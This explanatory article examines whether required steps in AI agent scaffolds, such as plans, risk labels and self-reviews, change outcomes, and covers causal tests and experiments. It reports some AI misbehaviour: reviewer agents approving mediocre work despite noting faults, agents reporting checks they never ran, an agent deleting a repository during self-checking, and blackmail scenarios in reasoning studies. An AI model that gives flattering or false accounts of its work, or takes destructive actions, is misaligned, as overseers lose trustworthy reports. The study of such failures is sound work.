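# Required steps that AI agents complete without effect: plans, risk labels and self-review

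## What it means for a required step to do no work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns. At each turn it calls a tool, such as a command line, file editor or web browser, and receives the result before producing its next action. The people who deploy agents often add required steps to the task, such as writing a plan before starting, grading the risk of each action, or reviewing the work before finishing. Some required steps change what the agent does, but others are inert, meaning that the agent completes them in full and at the right point, and the rest of the run goes as it would have without them.

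### Scaffold, trajectory, outcome

A language model only produces text. Separate software passes it the task, turns its text into tool calls and feeds the results back. That software and its standing instructions are called the scaffold, or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the scaffold and the model working together. Most required steps come from the scaffold. The instructions may require a plan, the form that the model fills in to call a tool may have a compulsory field for a risk grade, and a review may start automatically when the model tries to stop.

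A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' replies. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) write it in *RubricEM* as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where a_t is what the model outputs at turn t and o_t is what the tool returns. The model draws each a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the history, which is the task plus every earlier action and reply. So the same agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. The text of a required step also becomes part of the history, so it can affect later actions even if no program reads it.

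A required step is inert if removing it, and changing nothing else, would leave the agent with the same chances of taking each later action and reaching each outcome. A plan that makes one run succeed and another fail is not inert, even if the overall success rate stays the same.

The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

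### One agent and three requirements

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent must not delete a record with an open order. The agent must write a plan before its first command, and it plans to back up the database, list the duplicates, check them for open orders, merge them, and count the remaining records. It must also label the risk of every command as low, medium or high. It labels the backup low and the merge medium. Before it finishes, it must review the result, and it writes that the counts match and the work passes.

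The shop is fictional, but each of its requirements has a counterpart in real products. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* sets out a planning procedure for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex writes a plan file according to fixed rules, logs its decisions in it, and updates it at every stopping point with its progress and next steps.

OpenHands' *Security* explains that the coding agent's scaffold can add a required risk label, a field named `security_risk`, to the form for a tool call. The model fills it in along with the command. The label is low for reading and searching, medium for editing files or calling outside services, high for deleting files, running system commands or gaining extra privileges, and unknown for actions without a clear assessment. In the sample call, a command that deletes a cache folder is labeled high.

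GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code and submits it for a person to approve. According to GitHub's page on the agent's risks, the agent by default checks its code for security problems, gets a second opinion from GitHub's automated code reviewer, and tries to fix any problems they find before it completes the submission. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) also lists the project's own tests and a scan for leaked passwords and keys. These checks are self-review only in a loose sense, because a failing test can give the model a fact it did not have.

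### Five cases

Any of these steps can turn out in five ways. With the shop agent's final review as the example:

- Skipped: the agent merges the records and stops without a review.
- Reported but not done: the agent writes that it has checked the merged records, but the trajectory contains no command that opened them.
- Done but inert: the agent opens the records, writes "pass", and leaves the database exactly as it would have left it without looking.
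- Done and helpful: the agent finds a customer whose open order vanished in the merge and restores it from the backup.
- Done and harmful: to test the merge, the agent runs it a second time and deletes records that were correct.

Both of the last two cases have occurred in real agents. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with and without an instruction to run their finished work, inspect the output and fix any defects. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 without the instruction looked over its output files and counted their rows but missed a requirement about the direction of links in a network. With the instruction, it went back to that requirement, corrected the file and passed. On another task, Qwen3.7-Max checked its work in both conditions and passed without the instruction. In the instructed run, it deleted a code repository to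 prepare for a further test, lost a component that the deployment needed, and failed. These are single runs, and two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, but they show how a check can help or harm the result.

A reader of the trajectory can often spot a skipped step or a false report because the relevant commands are missing. An inert review is much harder to tell from a helpful one, because both may show a careful check followed by a good result. Only a comparison with other runs can show what would have happened without the review.

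### Nothing uses the result

A step can have no effect because nothing later depends on its output. Codex's plan tool comes close to this. OpenAI's first version, in a code change titled *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, came with an instruction to call `update_plan` with a short list of steps at the start of the task, again after finishing each step, and once more at the end with every step marked complete. The software does very little with these calls. In agcodex, an independent offshoot of Codex, the tool's source file, *plan_tool.rs*, contains a function that checks the plan's format, sends the plan to the user's display and returns the words "Plan updated", whatever the plan contains. A programmer's comment above the function begins, "This function doesn't do anything useful." The comment adds, however, that the tool forces the model to come up with a plan and write it down, and it marks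 the effect on performance as "TBD".

So the plan can still affect the outcome through the history, and Codex has since added a second way. When a conversation grows too long, the scaffold compresses it into a summary. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, explains that the prompts for compressing and resuming a task refer to the plan, which keeps the agent from repeating steps it has already finished. A plan may therefore be useful in a ten-hour task even if it has no effect in a ten-minute one. Even so, OpenAI turned the tool off by default on 31 August 2026. Vaughan advises leaving it off where another system already tracks the work, or where the agent runs unattended and nobody is watching the plan.

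The research agent that Li and colleagues built is at the other end of the range, because its design requires later steps to refer to the plan. The agent must write criteria for a good answer into its plan, then compare the evidence with those criteria after every search and again in a review before it writes. This design does not prove that the criteria improve the answer.

A risk label has an effect only if it is used by a gate, a check that can stop the agent from continuing. In OpenHands the gate is a separate setting, the confirmation policy. One policy asks the user to approve every action and another asks about none, and neither uses the label. The risk-based policy uses it, and by default pauses for actions labelled high or unknown and lets low and medium through. The risk level comes from a component called the analyzer, and OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* warns developers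 that "Setting an analyzer does not automatically change confirmation behavior". A developer who overlooks this can end up logging risk labels that no gate uses.

Under the default threshold, the shop agent's merge goes ahead with a label of medium and would also have gone ahead with a label of low. Only the distinction between medium and high affects the outcome, and a merge that deletes records should arguably be labeled high. The label is also unlikely to make the model reconsider the command if the model writes the command before the label, as in the sample call. The label can then have an effect only through the gate or on later turns.

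An inaccurate risk label can still stop the agent. One of OpenHands' sample scripts asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this harmless command as high risk, just to trigger the confirmation prompt.

### The result never changes

A step can also have no effect even when a gate depends on it, if its result is always the same. If the shop agent labels every command low risk, the gate lets every command through, just as it would with no labels. The repeated result has to be one that lets commands through. If the agent labelled every command high risk, it would stop at each one, and its owner would notice within minutes.

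Reviews also tend toward approval. In a post about scaffolds for long coding tasks, an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents grading their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Using a separate reviewing agent did not fix this at first. In early runs, the reviewer identified real faults, argued that they were minor, and approved the work anyway. Anyone skimming the review would have found sensible criticism, but the verdict did not follow from it. The engineer had to read the reviewer's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before the grading seemed reasonable.

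A step can work correctly even if its result never changes. If the shop agent only reads files, "low" is the right risk label every time. A gate can also go months without blocking anything and then stop a harmful deletion, so a step that had no effect on a hundred ordinary tasks may still have one on the next. Whether a step has an effect also depends on the model. The same engineer removed the scaffold's components one at a time to see which ones affected the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, the reviewer caught meaningful problems throughout. With the stronger Opus 4.6, it became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model already handled well, though it still helped on harder parts of the work. The planner remained useful with the newer model, because without a plan the agent built a less complete application.

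The instruction to perform a step can also have an effect, separate from the step itself. In the engineer's design experiments, an agent given the grading criteria in its prompt produced better first drafts, before any review, than an agent without them. Requiring a review might therefore improve the work even if the review itself adds nothing.

### Cost, assurance and the human reader

How much an inert step wastes depends on the step. A risk label in OpenHands adds a few words to a call the model was already making. Reviews can add far more. Zhang and colleagues tested gates that reject the agent's first attempt to finish and send it back to work, which raised the total cost to about 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the same agent without them. Some of the extra spending improved results, and the rest was wasted. Checks also take time. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20%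 faster* (2026) reports that running the checks in parallel cut validation time by 20%, and GitHub lets administrators switch off a check that is too slow for their project.

The less visible harm is to people who rely on the record. OpenHands lists an audit trail among the four purposes of its security system, and a manager who sees "low" beside every command in that trail will probably conclude that the run was safe. How sound that conclusion is depends on how often a dangerous command would have received a different label. Suppose that one in five of the shop agent's runs contains an error. If the review passes every run, one in five of the passed runs contains an error, and the owner has learned nothing from the word "pass". If the review caught half of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms, one in nine of the passed runs would contain an error.

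A step with no effect on the agent may still be useful to the person watching. The original Codex plan display had a progress bar and a tick beside each completed step so users could follow along, and the prompt in agcodex presents plans as a way to make complex work clearer for the user. Users can also act on a plan. In the plan mode that GitHub (2026) describes for its command-line agent, the user reviews the plan before the agent writes any code, and one stated aim is to catch misunderstandings early. A user who corrects the plan changes the outcome, even if the agent would have ignored its own plan.

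These judgements depend on what counts as the outcome, and task success is too narrow a measure. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks whether the agent resolved the ticket, verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. Suppose the shop agent labels its merge high, the gate pauses it, and a manager removes one customer with an open order from the list. The merge succeeds, as it would have without the label. Anyone who counted only finished merges would conclude that the label had no effect, although it prevented the one violation the shop cared about. Someone also has to decide in advance which rules count. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

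## How to test whether a step changes the outcome

The effect of a required step is the difference in how often the agent reaches a good outcome on the same task with and without the step. The comparison must use rates because the agent behaves partly at random. If the shop agent merges one customer list correctly in 70 of 100 runs with a final review and in 60 of 100 without it, the review adds about 10 percentage points on that list. Experiments usually report the average effect over many tasks, where gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

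Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of cause and effect, devised a notation for this. P(success | review) is the success rate among runs in which the agent happened to write a review. P(success | do(review)) is the success rate when an experimenter makes the review happen, whatever the agent would have done by itself. The effect of a step on task x is then

P(success | do(step), x) − P(success | do(no step), x)

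The same formula works for any other outcome, such as deleting a record with an open order.

### Why compliance and success go together

A tempting shortcut is to take the log of past runs and compare those that contain a proper review with those that do not. Suppose the shop agent reviews its work when it has time left, which is mostly on easy merges, and that the review does nothing at all. The log might look like this:

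| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy merges | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Hard merges | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) |
| All merges | 80 of 100 succeed (80%) | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) |

Reviewed runs succeed 30 points more often overall, but only because most of them were easy. If the agent instead reviewed mainly when something had gone wrong, a useful review would look harmful in the log.

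Sorting runs by difficulty helps only if someone has measured difficulty. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, treat difficulty as a hidden variable that influences both how a coding agent behaves and whether it succeeds. An experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which runs include the step, either at random or by running every task with and without it.

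Usually the experimenter controls only whether the agent is told to do the step, and agents sometimes ignore instructions. The safe comparison is still between all runs that received the instruction and all runs that did not. Discarding the runs that skipped the step would mix the step's effect with the effect of task difficulty, since the agent may skip the step when a task is going badly.

### Deleting the step or replacing it with filler

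The simplest test is to delete the step and run the same tasks again. This ablation measures the combined effect of everything removed, which is often more than the step's content. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares replays of the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan. Deleting that exchange removes the plan's content, but it also shortens the history, shifts the position of all later text and alters the flow of the conversation. Any of these changes could cause a difference between the replays.

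A placebo step has the same length and position as the real step but leaves out the relevant content. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated customer-service jobs for an online store. Some agents received a plan written in advance for the task. Others received shuffled words from the store's policy, with the same word count and wrapper around the text. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.17 points compared with the placebo, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36.

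A gap like that could also arise because scrambled text confuses the agent, so the experiment needs a third group with no plan at all. The group given scrambled text did 1.89 points better than the group with no plan, with an interval from −3.45 to 7.09, which shows no sign of harm but does not rule it out. The comparison does not test whether any readable text about the store would have worked as well as the plan. Zhang, Xu and Chen also have no record of what the plans' writer knew when writing them. If the writer had seen the correct solutions, the plans contained more help than an agent could give itself.

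Comparing a step with several placebos can show which parts of it affect the outcome. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studies notes in which a model predicts the result of each possible next action. One control is a neutral sentence of the same length as the real note. Another states the purpose of the action without predicting its result. If the purpose-only note works as well as the full one, the prediction adds nothing.

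Deleting a step can also fail to reveal its effect if another step does the same job. Suppose the shop agent's final review and an automatic test both detect when a customer's open order has vanished. Deleting only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither has an effect, even though deleting both lets the error through. Testing combinations of steps solves this problem. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests combinations of five parts of a scaffold, including planning and a self-evaluation prompt after each step. Five parts that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the agent, and each additional part doubles the number.

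A similar problem arises when the step recommends what the agent would have done anyway. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents tasks with two useful records to look up, A and B, in either order. In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna opened A first in 90.9% of runs with a plan that put A first, in 84.9% with no plan, and in 0.3% with a plan that put B first. Deleting the A-first plan lowered the share of runs that opened A first by 6 percentage points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered the share by 91. The agent's default depended on the order in which the account listed its records. In a separate set of retail tasks, reversing that order cut the share of no-plan runs that opened A first from 96.7% to zero.

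The 6 points are the gain for an operator who will only ever supply the A-first plan, while the 91 is the relevant figure for whether the agent follows plans. Neither number is evidence that the task goes better. When the same kind of plan stayed in place for whole retail tasks, it still controlled Luna's first lookup almost completely, but the success rate was 80.0% without a plan and 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans, and those differences are well within chance.

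### Changing what the step contains

An experimenter can also corrupt a step instead of removing it, for example by deleting the open-order check from the shop agent's plan or adding a wrong instruction. If the agent then makes the corresponding mistake, the plan was guiding it. This doesn't show that the original plan helped, because an agent that would have succeeded without a plan can fail by following a bad one. If the corruption has no effect, the agent may not have used the plan, or it may have read the plan, noticed the error and ignored it.

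Using another task's plan as the substitute avoids scrambled or obviously wrong text. The substitute is fluent, has the usual format and differs only in the task it addresses, so the comparison isolates task-specific content. The result depends on which plan the experimenter picks. A plan for a different merge would probably still include making a backup and counting the records, and if those general reminders are what help the agent, the swap will show no effect. A plan for processing refunds could mislead the agent and make the correct plan look more valuable than it is. Runs with no plan show which of these is happening. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* applies the same idea within a single decision, giving every candidate action a note that belongs to one of the others.

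The most direct edit to a review or risk label is to change the verdict, for example from "pass" to "fail" or from "medium" to "high". If the rest of the run stays the same, nothing depends on the verdict. If the run changes, the verdict can affect it, but the step may still have no effect in normal use because the agent never produces the other verdict. Checking for this requires a separate test, in which the experimenter gives the reviewer some correct merges and some with an order deliberately left out, and counts how often the verdict differs between them.

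All of these edits can distort the result because they put text into the history that the model did not write. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines edits to a model's reasoning in scenarios where it may resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, by another model or by the same model in other contexts changed its decisions only a little. Sentences the model produced when it regenerated its reasoning from that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The model may correct a sentence inserted from elsewhere, which makes the original sentence look less important than it was. A better method is to let the model write the step many times and compare what follows from versions with different content.

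### Replaying the run from just before the step

In a replay, the experimenter saves the conversation and the state of the files just before the step, then continues the run from there many times, sometimes with the step and sometimes without it. Both groups share the same beginning, so luck in the early part of the run cannot explain a difference between them. The experimenter must be able to restore the environment exactly, which for the shop agent means using a copy of the database, because a merge on live records cannot be replayed.

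A replay measures only what happens after the point where it starts. It misses any effect the requirement had earlier, such as the better first drafts the Anthropic engineer got by putting the grading criteria in the prompt.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses replay to find the step responsible for a failure. It replaces one step in a failed run, executes the rest again and checks whether the run now succeeds. Because it starts only from failed runs, it can't find steps whose replacement would have turned a success into a failure. The new run may also succeed by luck, so a fair test compares it with replays that start from the same point but let the agent choose the step.

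### Recoveries and disruptions

When every task runs once without the step and once with it, each pair of runs falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented result for 500 tasks:

| | Fails with the step | Succeeds with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the step | 150 | 30 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without the step | 20 (disruptions) | 300 |

The success rate is 64% (320 of 500) without the step and 66% (330 of 500) with it. The net gain of 2 percentage points is the 30 recoveries minus the 20 disruptions, divided by 500.

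Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, built their analysis on this table. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the step, r the share of those failures that the step recovers, and d the share of the successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

and the step helps when p > d/(r + d). In the invented example p is 36%, r is 16.7% and d is 6.3%, so the threshold is about 27% and the step helps. The same step would hurt an agent that failed on only 20% of its tasks, if r and d stayed the same. A good agent has little to recover and a lot to disrupt.

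The experiment used a critic, a separate small model that watched the agent and predicted failure. On tasks it had not seen, the critic scored 0.94 on a measure of how reliably it ranked failures above successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks were 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts; 30 from GAIA, a test for general assistants; and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld.

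Adding the accurate critic mostly lowered success rates. The table gives success rates without the critic and the range across its four versions (undo or warn, each with or without correcting the critic's probabilities for overconfidence).

| Agent | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
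| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On GAIA, no version improved any agent, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 46.7% to between 12.2% and 16.7%. The damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent already had the right answer. In one example, the agent knew which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic's interruption led it to run a series of searches until it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1 runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

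Better prediction would not have fixed the drop in success rate. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51.0% with the critic and 49.0% with equally frequent interruptions at random. The random interruptions serve as a placebo because they disrupt the agent without using the critic's information. More informative warnings did not reliably help either. Compared with the generic warning, an explanation written for the specific situation improved Qwen-3-8B's results, though not to the level without a critic, and reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

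Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying such a critic. Their 50-task ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave p of about 89%, r of 12% and d of 56%. Because p exceeded the resulting threshold of 82%, the formula predicted a benefit. On all 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points (p-value 0.014). However, the smallest change they could reliably detect was about 4 points, by their own power analysis, and they describe the gain as directional evidence.

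This success overstates how well the formula predicts. On the pilot's own tasks it cannot be wrong, because p > d/(r + d) simply restates that recoveries outnumber disruptions. Its value as a forecast depends on r and d staying the same on new tasks, and with a success rate near 11%, one pass through the pilot produced only about five successes from which to estimate d. The measured success rates are firmer evidence than the paper's pooled counts, which are hard to reconcile with them. For GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together, the counts show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would mean a clear gain, yet no version of the critic raised that model's success rate on either benchmark.

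Another problem with reading r and d as effects is that an agent that behaves partly at random produces recoveries and disruptions even when the step does nothing. If every task had the same 11% chance of success, running the agent a second time would "recover" 11% of the failures and "disrupt" 89% of the successes. The pilot's disruption rate of 56% is lower than the rate that chance alone would produce under that assumption.

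A step's effect should be compared with the noise floor, which is how often two runs of the same setup disagree. Vasudev and colleagues report that perfectly choosing the better of two finished HotPotQA runs would raise Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 68%. On average, a single run is already right in half of the cases where the two disagree, so the 11-point gain implies that they disagreed on about 22 of 100 questions, if both were ordinary runs without the critic. In one pass with the critic, they count 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, or 18 disagreements, so that pass looks no different from running the agent twice. MiniMax-M2.1's drop of about 26 points is far too large for noise to explain, and it recurred on every pass.

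### How many tasks a test needs

In the invented example, 450 of the 500 pairs had the same outcome with and without the step, so they don't show whether the step helps or hurts. The exact McNemar test uses only the other 50. If the step were inert, each of those pairs would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption. Fifty fair coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five, so p is about 0.20. The split would have had to be at least 33 to 17 for p to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

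That result does not show that the step has no effect. The 95% interval for its effect runs from roughly −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the step could do slight harm or produce a gain that many operators would want. To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter should decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter, say 2 points either way, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside that range.

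The number of tasks needed to detect a real gain depends on the share of pairs that differ, ψ, and the net gain, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 level, it is approximately

n = (1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

With 10% of pairs differing and a gain of 2 points, n is about 1,960 tasks. An experiment with 500 tasks would detect that gain less than a third of the time. So even if a step adds 2 points, one should expect a series of small ablations to all show "no significant difference".

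Ten percent is an optimistic figure for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They collected 60,000 trajectories across twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Over ten identical runs of the same combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

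Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, because rounding and the way servers process requests together cause small differences. In two such runs on a problem in the Django web framework, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or word fragments) and then diverged. One run continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

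The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 points. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, this implies that two identical runs disagree on about 22% of the 500 tasks. Putting 22.5% into the formula above raises the requirement from 1,960 to about 4,400 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues reach nearly the same number by another route. Their formula for the number of complete benchmark runs in each group is

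n ≥ 2·((1.96 + 0.84)·σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the improvement to detect. For a 2-point improvement it gives nine runs of 500 tasks, or 4,500 attempts with the step and 4,500 without. A 1-point improvement needs 36 runs in each group. Repeating the same tasks gives a more precise answer for those tasks, but it cannot show whether the step would help on different ones.

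An operator who cares about one recurring job faces the same difficulty. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. A single pairing's score typically varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and distinguishing the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that no single noise figure applies everywhere, so operators need to measure the spread on their own tasks and models.

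It is even harder to test whether a step prevents rare harms. If the shop agent deletes a protected record in one run out of 1,000, several hundred ordinary runs will probably contain no deletion for a risk label to prevent. Even 300 runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. Testing a safety step usually requires tasks that provoke the violation, but the result then applies to provoked cases.

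### SCAE: replaying coding runs

He and colleagues developed a formal version of the replay test, which they call SCAE. Their agent was Codex running GPT-5.5. It read a description of a software problem and had to name the files that needed changing, without editing anything. Let h_t be everything in the record before turn t, A_t the action at that turn and Y the outcome. The effect of replacing action a with action a′ is

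θ_t(a, a′) = E[Y | h_t, do(A_t = a′)] − E[Y | h_t, do(A_t = a)]

where E stands for the average over many possible continuations. This differs from deleting a step and starting the task again, because the history up to that turn stays fixed.

The method rests on three main assumptions:

- The record contains everything the model sees. This fails if the scaffold compresses the conversation and drops part of it.
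- The randomness in the model's choice of action is independent of the task's difficulty and of later chance events.
- The environment returns the same result whenever the agent repeats the same action in the same state.

If they hold, the model's own randomness acts like a coin flip at each turn. Among continuations from the same history, those in which the agent happens to choose a can stand in for an experiment that forces a:

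E[Y | h_t, do(A_t = a)] = E[Y | h_t, A_t = a]

This works only at points where the agent's choice varies between replays. At five of the ten points that He and colleagues probed, the agent made the same choice in every replay. At such points, SCAE inserts a different action, executes it and continues from the real result. This requires a fourth assumption, that a slightly more random version of the same agent might have chosen the inserted action.

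To follow a whole run, the method uses v_t, the expected outcome given the record up to and including turn t. The contribution of turn t is Δ_t = v_t − v_{t−1}, and the contributions add up exactly to the actual outcome minus the outcome expected at the start. In this study, each v_t was estimated by averaging the outcomes of eight replays. The replays started from five points in each run, so each measured contribution covers a stretch of the run rather than a single action.

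Two of the assumptions passed a check. The environment gave identical results when the researchers re-executed 100 actions three times each, and the scaffold never compressed a conversation. The independence of the model's randomness remains an assumption. The agent found all the right files in 94% of the 499 tasks, which left little room for change in simple success, so the researchers used the share of correct files that the agent named as the outcome.

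In the replays, no step had a demonstrable effect on the outcome. The researchers estimated 190 effects on 38 tasks, using 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours of computing. Of these estimates, 5.3% had a p-value below 0.05, about the share expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. How much the outcome varied between replays depended mainly on the task, and hardly at all on the step's position or the tool it used.

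This is weak evidence that the steps had no effect. With a simple success-or-failure outcome, a comparison of eight replays with eight others reaches p < 0.05 only if the groups differ by at least five successes, and correcting for 190 tests requires a much larger difference. Half of the stretches showed no variation across their replays. The actions were also ordinary searches and file reads, so the study did not test required plans or reviews.

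As a cheaper substitute, He and colleagues also asked a language model judge to read a run and name the decisive step. When the judge saw only the first 60% of the run, the step it chose was on average 21% of the way through. When it saw the whole run and the outcome, the average rose to 75%, and the chosen step was later in 59 of 70 runs. Part of this shift comes from the test's design, since the judge could not choose a step it had not seen, but random choices would have moved the average only from 30% to 50%. Knowing how a run ended seems to make the judge favor late steps that mention the right files, whether or not those steps changed anything.

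Tracing which outputs the agent later used can't replace an experiment either. The paper points out that a search with no results gives the agent nothing to use later, yet it may convince the agent to leave the correct folder. A long file can fill the agent's context without changing any later action.

### Project Ariadne: contradicting a reasoning step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, proposes a test that corrupts a step and then lets the agent continue. The agent answers a question q in a series of reasoning steps s₁, s₂, …, followed by an answer a. A second model rewrites step k so that it contradicts the original, for example by negating a premise or reversing cause and effect. This is the intervention do(s_k = s′_k). The agent then produces the remaining steps again and reaches a new answer a*. With S(a, a*) as the similarity of the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity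 score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score near zero means the contradiction left the answer unchanged. The test records a violation when the similarity is above a set threshold and the contradiction was strong enough that the answer should have changed. Khanzadeh calls this "causal decoupling". Researchers who study organizations use "decoupling" differently, to mean a gap between formal procedure and actual work.

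The experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o and reversed the logic of its first reasoning step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were.

| Type of question | Mean sensitivity φ | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematical logic | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case the agent had to continue from a statement denying that humans cause global warming, yet its answer was almost the same as before (similarity 0.97). Mathematics plausibly differs because a model can recall a well-known fact regardless of its reasoning, but often needs intermediate results to complete a calculation.

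The size of the experiment is unclear. The setup describes 500 questions, but the discussion reports 30 audited traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The table's rates of 92%, 96% and 20% for three separate groups require at least 40 traces in total, so they cannot come from those 30 alone. The paper also doesn't compare its results with answers from unedited reruns or harmless rewordings of the step, which would show how much φ varies without any contradiction.

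The test does not establish Khanzadeh's conclusion that the reasoning is a "narrative veneer" for decisions that the model makes from memory. The paper reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. In those runs, the edited step did change the reasoning that followed. That the agent recovered from a false statement about climate change does not show that the original, true statement had no influence. Testing for that influence would require removing the step or letting the model write it again, on questions that it cannot answer from memory.

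## Experiments on plans and standing instructions

Most coding agents work from a plan that they did not write. The scaffold's developers put it in the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the task. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested what such a plan does. They used SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold whose default prompt tells the model to fix a software bug in four phases:

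- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduction (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): change the code.
- Validation (V): run the tests on the changed code.

The scaffold does not enforce this order, so an agent that goes straight to the patch can still submit its work. Four models attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified under eight versions of the plan, for a total of 16,000 runs, not counting any repeats. The table shows the effects of the changes on three of the models. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, solved 39.4% of the problems with the standard plan, but a technical fault complicates its other results.

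| Plan in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (N, R, P, V) | 56.3% solved | 64.8% solved | 38.4% solved |
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop |
| Reproduction left out | Notable drop | Notable drop | Drop |
| Validation left out | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop |
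| Closing summary added | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | 191 to 196 problems solved |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Of the steps here, the closing summary comes closest to having no effect. The agent writes it after finishing the patch, so it can hardly affect whether the patch passes the tests. Someone reviewing the patch may still want it.

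### Compliance is a poor guide to effect

Liu and colleagues also scored how closely each run followed its plan. Their score combines three fractions:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order compliance (POC) looks at when each phase first appears. It is the largest number of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
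- Phase fidelity (PPF) falls when the agent does things outside the plan. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

In one failed run, the agent began a reproduction test at step 1, started navigating only at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Three of the four phases (reproduction, patch and validation) are in the planned order, so POC is 3/4. The other two fractions are 1, and PC is about 0.91. Another agent navigated, patched and submitted. It covered two of the four phases, in order, so PPC and POC are both 1/2 and PC is about 0.63.

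An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests gets a PPF of 4/5 and a PC of about 0.93. Liu and colleagues consider those extra tests useful, but running them lowers the score because PC measures how closely a run matches the plan, even when departing from the plan makes the run better.

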